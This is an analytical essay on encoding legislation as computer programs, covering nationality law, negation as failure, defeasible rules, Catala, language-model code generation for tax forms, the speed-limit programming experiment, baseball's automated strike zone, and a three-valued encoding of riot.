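The programmers repeatedly had to revise rules they had already written. Section 1(3) lets some people register as citizens if they are not already citizens under the two subsections before it, so the programmers had to make every earlier rule record which subsection had made someone a citizen. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents later marry, which affects who counts as the father, so they had to add a date to "P is a parent of X" and change every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to trial and error for existing legislation, and found that the ease of making a change was "largely a matter of luck".

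By December 1983, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team tested them on a limited number of real and imaginary people and never meant to build a working service.

### Terms the Act does not define

The Nationality Act contains phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English", and defines none of them. The team took the simplest approach and had the program assume that the vague term applies and attach it to the answer as a condition. For example, the program reports that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and a person has to find out whether he is. The team considered adding rules of thumb based on past cases but decided against it.

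The program handles discretion in much the same way. One clause lets the Secretary of State, if he thinks fit in special circumstances, read "twelve months" in an earlier subsection as "six years". The program has one rule for the twelve-month period and another for the six-year period, which also requires that the Secretary of State has decided to allow it.

This works for nationality because most of the conditions concern dates, places and parentage, and vague terms appear only at the lowest level of detail. In public order law, the vague term is often the test itself. The same method applied to section 12 of the Public Order Act would only restate the statute, which lets an officer impose conditions on a march if the officer reasonably believes that it may cause serious disruption.

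### When silence counts as "no"

A program also needs a way to establish that a condition is false. Prolog uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. This is sensible for a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but much less safe for evidence about people.

A crude encoding of the 2026 offence of concealing one's identity at a protest, with its defence for health reasons, might contain one rule and one fact:

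```
offence(X) if conceals_identity(X) and not health_reason(X)
conceals_identity(anna)
```

The program concludes that Anna has committed the offence. She may be wearing a mask because she is having chemotherapy, but nobody has asked her, and the program treats an unasked question as if the answer were no. If someone later records this reason, the program no longer reaches that conclusion.

Section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act treats a newborn infant found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Sergot and colleagues tested what would happen if the program used negation as failure to show the contrary. When nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies. It therefore concludes that neither does and refuses citizenship to the infants the provision is meant to protect. The team avoided this by requiring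 information that the parents did not qualify, which the program requests only after someone has identified both of them.

The choice of which condition to negate therefore sets a presumption. If a program classifies an assembly as peaceful unless it can prove violence, an assembly with an empty record counts as peaceful, in line with the UN Human Rights Committee's presumption. If the program instead requires proof of peacefulness, missing evidence, such as footage lost to a broken camera, is enough for it to classify the assembly as disorder.

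Programs can handle missing information in better ways. In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, Kowalski points out that negation as failure turns every "if" into "if and only if", whether or not the legislature meant that. He proposes that programmers declare the terms for which they have listed every way of satisfying them, and use negation as failure only for those terms. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) describes a system that distinguishes evidence that something is false from an absence of evidence. If it is unclear whether a family's documents are valid, the system works out the result for valid documents and for invalid ones.

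Courts sometimes treat silence as "no". A Japanese system called PROLEG represents the arguments open to each side and, according to *JusticeBot* (2023), assesses certain points only if a party raises them. That is fair when the party knows about the point and has a chance to raise it, but Anna has had no chance to raise anything when a camera flags her mask.

### Rules with exceptions

Statutes tend to give a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. A programmer can add each exception to the general rule as a further condition, but must get the direction of the logic right. Section 40(5) of the Nationality Act says that the Secretary of State shall not deprive someone of citizenship unless satisfied that their remaining a citizen is not conducive to the public good. Kowalski shows that if a programmer codes this as "if the Secretary of State deprives someone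 of citizenship, then he is satisfied", the program infers from every deprivation that he was satisfied, so it can never detect an unlawful one. The condition belongs instead in the rules that give him the power to deprive someone of citizenship.

The alternative is to keep the exception separate and write the general rule as a defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule applies. For example, marchers may follow their planned route unless a senior officer has imposed a different one, and that exception applies unless the officer had no power to impose it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) identifies such chains of "unless" as a weak point for language models that evaluate rules directly, whereas defeasible logic gives each "unless" a fixed meaning.

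When two rules conflict, the program must also specify which one prevails. Under long-standing legal maxims, a specific rule beats a general one, a higher authority beats a lower one, and a later rule beats an earlier one. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues applied these maxims while encoding parts of the Italian Criminal Code in *XAI-LAW* (2026), and found that the maxims can favour opposite outcomes. In 2008 Italy's Court of Cassation classified neck pain as an illness, so causing it could amount to the crime of personal injury. In 2022 a lower court in Bari held that it was merely pain. The Bari ruling is later but the Cassation ruling has higher authority, so the program marks the case as a contradiction and leaves it unresolved, which seems right.

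Catala is a programming language built around defeasible rules. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, demonstrate it on section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their main home exclude some of the profit from their taxable income. The general limit is $250,000. A later paragraph raises it to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. Slightly simplified, the code is:

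```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
    under condition paragraph_A_applies
    consequence equals $500,000
```

The programmer places each piece of code directly below the paragraph of the statute it translates, so that a lawyer can check the two together. A definition has the underlying form ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j : c⟩, where the e's are exceptions, j is the condition for the general rule and c is that rule's result. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it supplies the answer. If none applies, the answer is c when j is true, and there is no answer when j is false. If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops with an error.

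Without the word "exception", a qualifying couple would have two limits of equal rank, and the program would stop when it reached their case. The programmer therefore has to decide which provision prevails, and the choice is visible in the code. Catala also has no built-in length for a year, so the programmer has to look up the regulation that sets it at 365 days for this section. But conditions in Catala are false by default, so users still have to watch for missing evidence.

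### One answer for each meaning

A priority settles a conflict between rules, but it doesn't help when one word could reasonably mean several things. *XAI-LAW* treats vague terms in a more interesting way than the conditional answers of 1986. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the computer finds every consistent set of conclusions that the facts and rules allow, even if there are several.

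Under the Italian code, snatching something is snatch theft, but it becomes robbery if the thief uses violence against the person. Which offence applies depends partly on how closely the object adheres to the victim's body. Earrings fixed through the earlobes adhere tightly and a loosely held bag does not, but there is no objective scale for the cases in between. Dovier and colleagues therefore define several levels of adherence and a rule that selects one. The program produces a separate answer set for each level, so the user can see where the offence changes.

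New evidence removes some of the answers. The paper's example is a photograph showing a gap between a victim's handbag and her waist, which the programmer adds as a constraint on the possible levels. (If higher numbers mean a tighter fit, as the paper's earring example suggests, the printed constraint excludes the loose end of the scale, which is the wrong one. Such slips are easy to make in code that looks perfectly reasonable.)

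Conclusions that appear in every answer set are fairly safe, because they don't depend on how the vague term is read. Those that appear in only some need a closer look. For example, an officer may have to decide whether closing a hospital road for forty minutes is "prolonged" disruption. A programmer could enter thresholds of 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The program would then report that the closure is prolonged under the 30-minute threshold but not under the other two, which is more accurate than a single "no".

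The tool doesn't determine which reading is correct, and the programmer chose the three numbers. The number of answers also grows quickly, because three vague terms with four possible meanings each can produce 64 combinations. Dovier and colleagues recommend the tool as support for judges. They refined it on past verdicts, adding exceptions when the rules proved too strict. They report how fast it runs but not how often it gets new cases right.

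### What governments choose to code

Governments have taken up these methods under the name Rules as Code. The OECD uses de Sousa's definition of the term, which is drafting rules in languages that computers can read and use. Diver explains in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that there is little agreement about its purpose. Some advocates want to draft the code and the text together, so that each exposes mistakes in the other before the law takes effect. Other projects publish code for businesses to build into their own compliance systems, or use it to deliver public services. A few people have proposed that legislatures enact the code itself as law, though most people in the field don't aim for this. One advocate, Waddington, says that Rules as Code is not really about automating legal decisions.

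Diver worries that code can acquire authority nobody gave it. If a benefits office treats an online calculator's output as legally accurate, that output in effect determines the claim, even when it is legally wrong.

The projects mostly choose provisions that already resemble calculations. Merigoux and colleagues list tax, family benefits, pensions and monetary penalties, where the law defines its categories well and officials aren't generally expected to use judgement. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), citing the Dutch projects RegelRecht and Regelspraak, similarly attributes the concentration on tax to its rules being more calculative and less open-textured than most. Success with such provisions is good evidence that code can handle complicated law, but weak evidence about public order law, where the difficulty lies in the open-textured words these projects avoid.

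Even for tax and benefits, it is hard to know whether the code is right. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) surveys earlier projects and finds that they checked their code against official software, calculators, the code itself or a single official outcome. None used independent records of real outcomes across different versions of the law. Official software can also be wrong. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the French government's implementation of family benefits.

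### Letting a language model write the code

Translating law into code by hand is slow and expensive. The US tax authority's Direct File system took more than two years and cost $16 million. Researchers have therefore tried using large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write both prose and code.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested this on US tax forms and their instructions. Each model wrote a program, which the researchers ran on accountant-prepared tax returns that had not been used to write the code. They compared code written in one pass with code that the model revised after running it. They also tried their own method, which uses a separate set of worked returns to find the box on the form where an error occurs. The model then rewrites the code for that box.

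| Model | One pass | Ordinary revision | Han and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

The figures are the share of returns that the program calculated entirely correctly. Claude Opus 5.5's first attempt got 89.3% of individual boxes right but only about half of the returns, because an error in one box carries into later boxes that depend on it. Revision greatly improved the results of every model in the table. The new method was far better than ordinary revision for GPT-5.5, worse for three of the other models and no different for GPT-6.

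The paper's abstract compares the method's 100% with 66% for the most advanced language model alone. The 66% comes from GPT-6 calculating the returns directly, with web searches but without writing a program. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for using code to do the arithmetic than for this way of repairing the code. The samples are also small. Judging by the percentages, the generated code was tested on about 40 returns and direct calculation on about 50, although the paper describes a test set of 51.

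Tax forms are a favourable case, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Officials have already turned the statute into numbered boxes with instructions for ordinary taxpayers, and a worked return gives the correct value for every box. The evidence for statutes is thinner. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala. It found that 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid, meaning that it followed Catala's grammar but could still have misstated the law.

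In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4, a model from 2023, translate four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm. Two of those imposed duties on the wrong people, in one case below a code comment that stated the expected result correctly. Because the test used only four statements and an old model, it is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. It does show that running the code is not enough to find them, and that someone has to know what the provision requires.

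### The judgement that remains

An accountant may have a worked example for a tax return, but no worked example settles whether a new protest causes "serious" disruption. A language model might help by filling in the inputs. *Machina Pauliana* uses hand-written Catala code and has a language model resolve the facts and terms the code needs, which moves the judgement from the programmer to the model. *JusticeBot* leaves the judgement to the user and provides summaries of past cases to help with open-textured terms.

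In all these languages, a programmer can write what follows if the closure of the hospital road is prolonged, and can have the program record who decided that it was. None of the languages contains a rule for deciding whether a closure is prolonged, unless a programmer makes one up. If the officer enters "yes", the program will correctly apply the rule it was given and deduce that the disruption counts towards the power to impose conditions, even if the officer's answer is wrong.

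## How much does the programmer decide?

An officer who enters "yes" for "prolonged" has made a judgement. Programming a speed limit also takes judgement, although it seems to require only comparing two numbers. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and three academics from West Point, the US military academy, gave 52 programmers one car's speed record and asked each to write a program that issued mock tickets. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

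### One commute, 52 programs

The record came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute. The researchers added a second dataset of speed limits, which they built by hand to be realistic. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks for the task. They did not collaborate.

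The researchers gave three groups of programmers different instructions. They told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Another group worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked and the researchers also explained aloud. The third group seems to have coded the intent of the law, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes as tolerating minor infractions.

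The students could all compare a speed with a limit, but their programs differed because the law left other questions open, such as how many offences a driver commits by speeding for two minutes. This rarely matters when an officer with a speed gun takes a reading and writes a ticket. When a sensor records speed continuously, the programmer has to decide how many offences to count.

Suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. The car travels at 53 for 90 seconds, drops to 49 for five seconds, and then travels at 57 for 30 seconds. Later it reaches 63 for four seconds on a downhill stretch.

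| How the program counts (invented figures) | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| One for each reading above 50 | 124 |
| One for each unbroken period above 50 | 3 |
| The same, but ignoring dips shorter than ten seconds | 2 |
| One for each unbroken period above 55 | 2 |
| One for each unbroken period above 60 | 1 |
| One for each period above 60 that lasts at least five seconds | 0 |

All of these programs read the data correctly. Even the two that issue two tickets do so for different driving, because one counts the stretches at 53 and 57 as a single offence and the other does not count the driving at 53. If the sensor recorded twice a second, the first program would issue 248 tickets for the same driving.

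These choices differ in kind. How many offences a driver has committed is a question of law, and the fine depends on the answer. A tolerance of 5 or 10 km/h is closer to discretion. Ars Technica notes that most American officers allow 5 to 10 mph before they consider a ticket, and a programmer who copies that habit turns each officer's freedom to be lenient into a fixed entitlement for everyone. Part of the tolerance may also allow for sensor error, which is a question of evidence. A programmer can settle all of this with one line of code and may not notice that the questions are separate.

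Another reason for a tolerance is that a program without one would fine a driver who was trying to obey the limit. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly at it.

Protests raise the same counting problem. If protesters block a road for 19 minutes, open it for two minutes to let an ambulance through, and then block it for another 19, a program must count this as either one disruption of 40 minutes or two of 19. If "prolonged" means more than half an hour, the protest meets that standard only if the program counts one disruption.

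The experiment is limited as evidence because it used a single drive and the programmers were students with no legal training. Some of the spread must come from the researchers' instructions, since a group told to follow the letter of the law should issue more tickets than one told to overlook small infractions. Practical Ethics gives one range for all 52 programs, which doesn't show how far programmers with the same instructions disagreed. But anyone who automates a speed limit faces the questions in the table, however experienced they are.

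Robohub reports that the researchers later asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by the programs they had written. All said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that an algorithm requires people to make every decision about context in advance. An officer can wait to see whether a driver was going downhill, but a programmer has to decide beforehand whether hills matter and whether the program will have data about them.

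### Seven years on the strike zone

Professionals at Major League Baseball (MLB) spent seven years, compared with the students' two weeks, automating a rule that the league's own rulebook defines clearly. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an invisible space above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter. Otherwise it is a "ball", which counts against the pitcher.

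In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied how the league built its Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which now tracks pitches with 12 high-speed cameras. They interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans, attended games and reviewed league documents. They found that ABS enforces a different strike zone from the rulebook's.

| | Rulebook | ABS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batter's stance | 53.5% of standing height |
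| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batter's stance | 27% of standing height |
| Shape | A solid space above home plate | A flat plane at the midpoint of the plate |

For a batter 1.80 metres tall, the strike zone in baseball's automated ball-strike (ABS) system runs from about 49 to 96 centimetres above the ground. If he crouches lower, the rulebook zone shrinks but the ABS zone stays the same.

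The league replaced stance with height for technical reasons. It began with height in 2019, then tried to measure stance in 2023 after upgrading its cameras. For that trial it set the top of the zone eight inches above the midpoint of the hips, which departed from the rulebook. The tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder. The league returned to height in 2024 because of concerns about the data's reliability. Height is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for the stance specified in the rule.

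The choice of percentages had more to do with entertainment. The league tried 56% and 28% in 2021, then 51% and 27% in 2022, before settling on the present figures. It wanted batters to hit more balls into play because fans want more action. But when it shrank the zone to reduce strikeouts, pitchers gave up more walks, in which the batter goes to first base without hitting the ball. The present figures reduced strikeouts slightly.

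Moving the top of the strike zone from 51% to 56% of the same batter's height raises it by nine centimetres. Wang and colleagues cite league officials' figure of 0.17 inches, about four millimetres, for the tracking system's median error. The league's choice of definition could therefore move the boundary about twenty times as far as a typical measurement error would, and a test of the cameras alone would not have detected that effect.

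The change of shape is the most revealing because the league could code the rule as written, and did. In 2019 ABS used a three-dimensional zone. A curveball drops steeply as it crosses the plate, so it can clip that zone near an edge and be a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually call such pitches balls. Players complained about the new calls, and the league switched to a flat plane. It tried the plane at the front of the plate, among other positions, then moved it back to the midpoint after umpires identified pitches that nobody would accept as strikes.

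The rulebook defines the strike zone but also makes the umpire's judgement final, and generations of players had learned the zone that umpires called, so it is debatable whether the league abandoned its own rule. Even with accurate cameras, the league had to choose between the written definition and the settled practice.

Fans don't seem to mind that the ABS zone differs from the rulebook zone, perhaps because they rarely see the difference. One fan told Wang and colleagues that the system was "99% accurate". When ABS reviews a call, the stadium plays a ten-second animation that shows the ball against the ABS zone but not the rulebook zone.

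### Challenges instead of full automation

The league also had to decide how often to use the system. It tested full automation, in which ABS called every pitch and the umpire heard the result through an earpiece. It also tested a challenge format, in which the umpire calls every pitch and a team can appeal to ABS. A team can keep challenging until it has lost two challenges in a game. The league surveyed opinion in 2024.

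| Preferred format | Players and coaches | Fans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenges | 54% | 47% |
| Human umpires only | 38% | 30% |
| Full automation | 8% | 23% |

The league adopted the challenge format for every regular-season game in 2026. In the top minor league in 2024, teams made an average of only 3.9 challenges a game, or roughly 1% of pitches. ABS makes the final call on those pitches, which reverses the usual arrangement of a person checking a machine.

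Wang and colleagues explain the preference partly by "pitch framing", in which a catcher moves subtly to make a doubtful pitch look like a strike. Full automation would make this skill useless, while the challenge format preserves it and adds the skill of knowing when to appeal. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what people want from law enforcement, because few people would want to keep human police officers just to preserve suspects' ability to deceive them. Umpires may also see things differently from players. Several executives said that some umpires would prefer full automation to having their calls checked in public.

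Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This describes a batter's position well, because he can't appeal from ABS to the rulebook, but it goes too far as a claim about law. A driver with 124 tickets can ask a court to hold that the program misapplied the speed limit, and the court can do so only if the speed limit is separate from the program.

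### Literal and purposive coding

The students who followed the letter of the law and the league's engineers in 2019 all coded literally, meaning they turned the words of a provision into conditions without consulting anything else. A purposive coder also asks what the provision is for and chooses conditions that serve that aim. The sleeping passenger in Fuller's railway station is guilty under literal coding. He might escape conviction under purposive coding, but someone first has to decide what the ban was meant to achieve.

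In an Australian project, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) started with the literal approach and found it insufficient. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* describes how they encoded a 2019 statute on the design and sale of financial products. The statute requires a company that issues such a product to publish a "target market determination", which describes the customers the product is meant for. Realta Logic, a company that worked on code for automated compliance systems, funded the project and took part in it.

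Three legally trained research assistants wrote the code. They began with only the words of the Act and listed every ambiguity they couldn't settle that way. They and the project's academics then looked at other relevant material. Realta decided how to resolve each ambiguity, and the assistants coded its decision.

The coders had to make some choices before they reached any difficult word. One section concerns conduct that "caused, or is likely to cause" a class of people to suffer "loss or damage". A coder can write this as one predicate or four, since either verb can go with either noun. The team kept such phrases whole unless that would make the code legally inaccurate, so they had to take a view on whether "loss" and "damage" differ in law.

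Another section requires a company to keep certain information. In simplified notation, the team's first version was:

```
information if item_A and item_B and item_C
must_record(information) if information and circumstances_apply
```

The team replaced this with a separate duty for each item, because the first version did not connect the duty clearly to the things the company had to record. Oddly, under the first version, a company that has only items A and B need not record anything, because the program can't establish "information". With separate duties, the company must record both, so the way the rule is structured changes who is breaking the law.

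Two other sections of the Act use identical words for a product "on offer" to retail clients. The team gave each section its own predicate because one prohibits conduct and the other concerns record-keeping. That decision is debatable, because a user can answer "yes" to one predicate and "no" to the other about the same product on the same day. A single predicate would have prevented this.

The Act was less helpful on its central term, "target market", which it defines by referring to another provision that relies on "the ordinary meaning of the term". A dictionary might supply that meaning, but Burdon and colleagues thought its definition could make the term wider or narrower than intended.

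The hardest provision requires a determination to make it "reasonable to conclude" that customers who get the product would likely be in its target market, and that the product would likely suit their likely objectives, finances and needs. The coders could translate this literally by repeating the Act's wording, much as the British Nationality Act program repeated "good character". A business using the code would still have to work out what "reasonable" required.

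The team therefore turned to a guide in which the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the financial regulator, tells companies to describe the target market with "objective, tangible parameters" and enough detail. These requirements are much easier to check than "reasonable", but the Act doesn't contain them, and Australian courts have held that regulatory guidance has no legal effect. A company may be able to use code based on the guide to work out how to satisfy the regulator, but it can't use that code with the same confidence to determine what the law requires.

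Burdon and colleagues reject purely literal coding for two main reasons. The stronger is that Australian courts interpret a provision by its text, context and purpose, so a coder who considers only the text follows a method the courts no longer use. The other is that literal code was of limited use to a business. This is true, but it isn't a legal defect, because the Act leaves the same words open to interpretation.

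The project also gives some reason to think that lawyers would have disagreed in the speed-limit experiment, as the students did. Burdon and colleagues cite an earlier study of copyright law by Witt and others, in which coders with similar legal training worked together and still encoded the same text in significantly different ways. They also cite a finding that the grammar alone of a two-sentence provision allowed 48 possible readings, some much more plausible than others.

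### Would a better specification help?

The programmers in the speed-limit experiment may have disagreed because their instructions were poor. If they had all been told to issue one ticket for each unbroken period of at least five seconds above 60, every correct program would have given the driver in the invented example no tickets. The researchers partly agree, and recommend careful specifications and rigorous testing to limit the variation.

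This reply is largely right for numerical rules. A good specification can get programmers to agree, and examples with known answers can show where they still read it differently. But somebody had to choose 60 and five seconds. Those are still legal choices, made by the specification's author instead of the programmer.

Baseball's automated ball-strike system (ABS) sets the strike zone at exact percentages of each batter's height, so it would give the same answers however many engineers coded it. It would have been just as consistent with the top of the zone at 51% or 56%, but different pitches would have been strikes. Consistency shows that a program follows its specification, but the specification may still not match the rule.

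Governments also usually buy one program rather than commissioning 52 and comparing them, so no one sees how much the results could vary. A program that issued 124 tickets might provoke complaints, but one that issued three would look sensible, and few people would question the number.

The best argument for a specification is that people can read it before the program runs. A legislature or a court can examine a sentence such as "ignore dips shorter than ten seconds" much more easily than the code that implements it. The wording can also show which choices need approval, and from whom.

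### Who may make the choice

A programmer should decide neither how far over the limit a driver can go before being fined nor how many offences the driver has committed. A police force with discretion over tickets can set a tolerance, and many speed cameras already fine drivers only when they exceed the limit by several miles an hour. Wang and colleagues note that income from fines also influences debates about such thresholds, which is a good reason to make the choice public. The legislature or the courts should determine how to count a driver's offences.

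This question is unusually easy to answer in baseball, because the same organisation runs the competition and designed the system. The league could adopt a new strike zone after consulting players and umpires. Amending the rulebook as well might have been tidier, but no outside contractor had taken over the league's authority.

In the Australian project, a private company, Realta, decided how to resolve the ambiguities, with advice from legal academics. It was entitled to do this for its own product. A business that buys the code can rely on Realta's reading as it might rely on a lawyer's opinion, and a court remains free to disagree. But if a regulator used the same code to decide which companies to penalise, Realta's interpretation would affect companies that had never chosen it and might not know it was an interpretation.

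Something similar can happen without any official decision to adopt the code. At the conference where Hartzog and his co-authors presented their experiment, the law professor Harry Surden pointed to TurboTax, a program many Americans use to prepare their tax returns. According to Robohub, he said that the program involves many judgements about tax law and that the tax authority accepts them more or less without question. A taxpayer can ignore the software and file a different return, whereas a driver ticketed by an automated camera has to challenge the result afterwards.

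The researchers proposed a standards body for automated enforcement and code that anyone could inspect. Both would help people find the choices, although inspection is of limited use to a driver who can't read code, and a standards body has only the authority that a legislature gives it. For a speed limit, a legislature could reasonably delegate the remaining details, such as how long a dip in speed must last to separate two offences. It would be delegating far more with "serious disruption", because the specification's author would have to supply the threshold itself.

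## What happens when the definition of riot is coded?

Riot looks better suited to code than "serious disruption" because its definition in section 1 of the *Public Order Act 1986* contains a number and divides the offence into elements that a programmer can test one at a time. The pseudocode below, which is invented like the cases that follow it, gives each element its own predicate. G stands for a group of people.

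```
riot(G) if
    twelve_or_more(G)
    and present_together(G)
    and all_use_or_threaten_violence(G)
    and all_violence_unlawful(G)
    and share_common_purpose(G)
    and would_frighten_firm_person(G)
```

The last predicate is shorthand for the "person of reasonable firmness" test. The code tests only whether a riot took place, and another rule is needed to determine who is guilty of it.

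The programmer first has to decide who belongs in G. If G is everyone on a march of 2,000 people, one peaceful marcher makes `all_use_or_threaten_violence` false, and the program will never find a riot there. If the programmer weakens the predicate to "someone in G uses violence", one person throwing a bottle can make the program classify the whole march as a riot. Neither version follows the Act, which requires at least twelve people who each use or threaten unlawful violence for a common purpose. The program therefore has to test people individually and count those who pass. `twelve_or_more` is the easiest predicate to write, but the program can't evaluate it until it has evaluated most of the others.

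The programmer also has to decide how long to keep counting, since the twelve need not act at the same time. Ormerod and Laird (2018) explain in *Offences against public order*, a chapter of a criminal law textbook, that once twelve people have used or threatened violence, the riot continues for as long as they stay together for the common purpose and at least one of them is still violent. A program that counted violent people in each frame of a video would miss twelve people who threw one brick each over ten minutes, while one that counted over a whole day might add together unrelated fights. The Court of Appeal faced a similar problem when prosecutors charged a protester with a single count of violent disorder for using violence against police twice during a protest. It accepted that these were separate incidents.

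### Who could answer each question

The six predicates need different kinds of evidence.

| Predicate | Kind | What would settle it | Who could supply it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve or more | Countable | A count of the people who meet the other tests | Officers, witnesses, camera operators |
| Present together | Observable | Where each person was, and when | Officers, witnesses, camera operators |
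| Using or threatening violence | Observable, but some threats need interpretation | Footage or accounts of blows, missiles, gestures and words | Witnesses, victims, camera operators |
| Violence unlawful | State of mind and evaluative | What each person believed about the danger, and whether the force was reasonable | The person and witnesses for the belief; a court for reasonableness |
| Common purpose | State of mind | Messages, chants and coordinated conduct | Participants and witnesses; a court draws the inference |
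| Would frighten a firm person | Evaluative | A full account of the scene, followed by a judgement | Witnesses for the account; a court for the judgement |

A program that works from people's positions needs a distance in metres to decide whether they are "present together". The Court of Appeal chose not to provide one in *R v NW* (2010). In that case, a 15-year-old schoolgirl in Croydon got into a struggle with a police officer after her friend dropped litter. A crowd gathered, by some accounts as large as 100 people, and several joined in. The girl appealed against her conviction for violent disorder, arguing that she had not been acting with the others. The court held that "present together" means no more than being in the same place at the same time. It declined to define the phrase more precisely, because a jury should give ordinary words their ordinary meaning.

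Threats of violence are harder to observe than violence itself. Ormerod and Laird discuss a civil case in which insurers had to prove that a gang's attack on a building was a riot. The judge held that gang members who weren't breaking down the door or throwing petrol bombs were still threatening violence by their presence. Ormerod and Laird object that people can share a purpose with attackers without using or threatening violence themselves. Their objection fits the wording of section 1 better, but an appeal court upheld the finding of riot. A programmer has to choose between the two readings, and the choice could decide whether a group reaches the twelve people required for a riot.

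Unlawfulness combines a question about the defendant's state of mind with one that calls for an evaluation. AOL's *Questions for jury to consider in case against Ben Stokes* (2018) reproduces the written questions that the judge gave the jury when the England cricketer was tried for affray that year. One was whether Stokes genuinely believed that he needed to use violence to defend himself or someone else. If he did, or may have done, the jury had to decide whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances as he saw them.

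A common purpose doesn't require a plan. According to Ormerod and Laird, people who arrive one by one and by chance can come to share one, and the purpose itself may be lawful, such as persuading an employer to take back a dismissed colleague. But the prosecution has to prove that all twelve shared it, including any who have not been charged. Footage of people moving in step is evidence of a common purpose, but someone still has to infer the purpose from it.

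No measurement can settle whether a bystander would fear for their safety. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most serious crime in England and Wales, expects little difficulty with this element in most riot cases. Its *Public Order Offences incorporating the Charging Standard* also cites an affray case that shows how the test may not be met. If an attacker is interested only in one victim, a bystander may have no reason to fear for their own safety, so two fights with the same number of blows can produce different answers.

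### True, false and undetermined

An observer often cannot answer "yes" or "no" to one of these questions, so the code can give each predicate a third value, "undetermined". The table shows how "and" combines any two predicates.

| A and B | B is true | B is undetermined | B is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A is true** | True | Undetermined | False |
| **A is undetermined** | Undetermined | Undetermined | False |
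| **A is false** | False | False | False |

A single false predicate rules out riot, even if the others are undetermined. If no predicate is false but at least one is undetermined, the program can't make a finding either way. Logicians call this scheme strong Kleene logic. The alternative is weak Kleene logic, where an undefined part makes the whole undefined, as *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) explains. Under the weak version, the program couldn't rule out riot at a silent vigil until someone had established whether the mourners shared a common purpose. The strong version suits a legal definition better, because a court that finds no violence doesn't need to consider the purpose.

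Six predicates with three values each have 3⁶, or 729, possible combinations. Only one of them, with every predicate true, establishes riot. Another 63 have no false predicate but at least one undetermined one, which prevents a finding. The other 665 have at least one false predicate and exclude riot. These counts are not probabilities, because the combinations are not equally likely in practice. The code can exclude riot more often than it can establish it because one well-supported "no" is enough to exclude riot, while a finding of riot needs six well-supported "yes" answers.

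The test for twelve or more people also has three possible values. Let c be the number of people who certainly count towards the twelve and m the number who might. `twelve_or_more` is true if c is at least 12, false if c + m is less than 12, and undetermined otherwise.

This formula is sometimes too cautious. Suppose 25 bottles fly out of a packed group of forty people at the same moment, and nobody can see who threw them. If no one can throw more than two at once, at least thirteen people threw a bottle. But each of the forty is only a possible thrower, so c is 0, m is 40, and the program returns "undetermined". A jury could accept the minimum of thirteen without identifying the throwers. Ormerod and Laird quote an appeal judge who said that a jury may be sure at least three people took part in violent disorder without being able to say who most of them were. The programmer should therefore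 let the user enter a minimum number directly, as well as a record for each person.

A criminal trial has to end in a verdict, so a jury can't leave an element undetermined. The jury in Stokes's trial first had to decide whether he used or threatened violence towards another person. If they were sure he did, they went on to the next question. If he did not, "or he may not have done", they had to acquit, so doubt had the same effect as a "no".

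The same principle requires the opposite treatment of self-defence. Durham University's *England and Wales Jury Directions* includes the sample question "Are we sure that John was not acting in lawful self-defence?" If the jurors are unsure, they can't find that the violence was unlawful. The problem with negation as failure takes another form here. A programmer who wrote a `self_defence` predicate and treated doubt as "no" would reverse the rule and count the violence as unlawful.

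During a live event, doubt may last only a few minutes. An officer who sees "riot: false" might stop looking for a twelfth attacker whom another witness is about to identify. The program should therefore keep the third value and leave it to a court to acquit where doubt remains.

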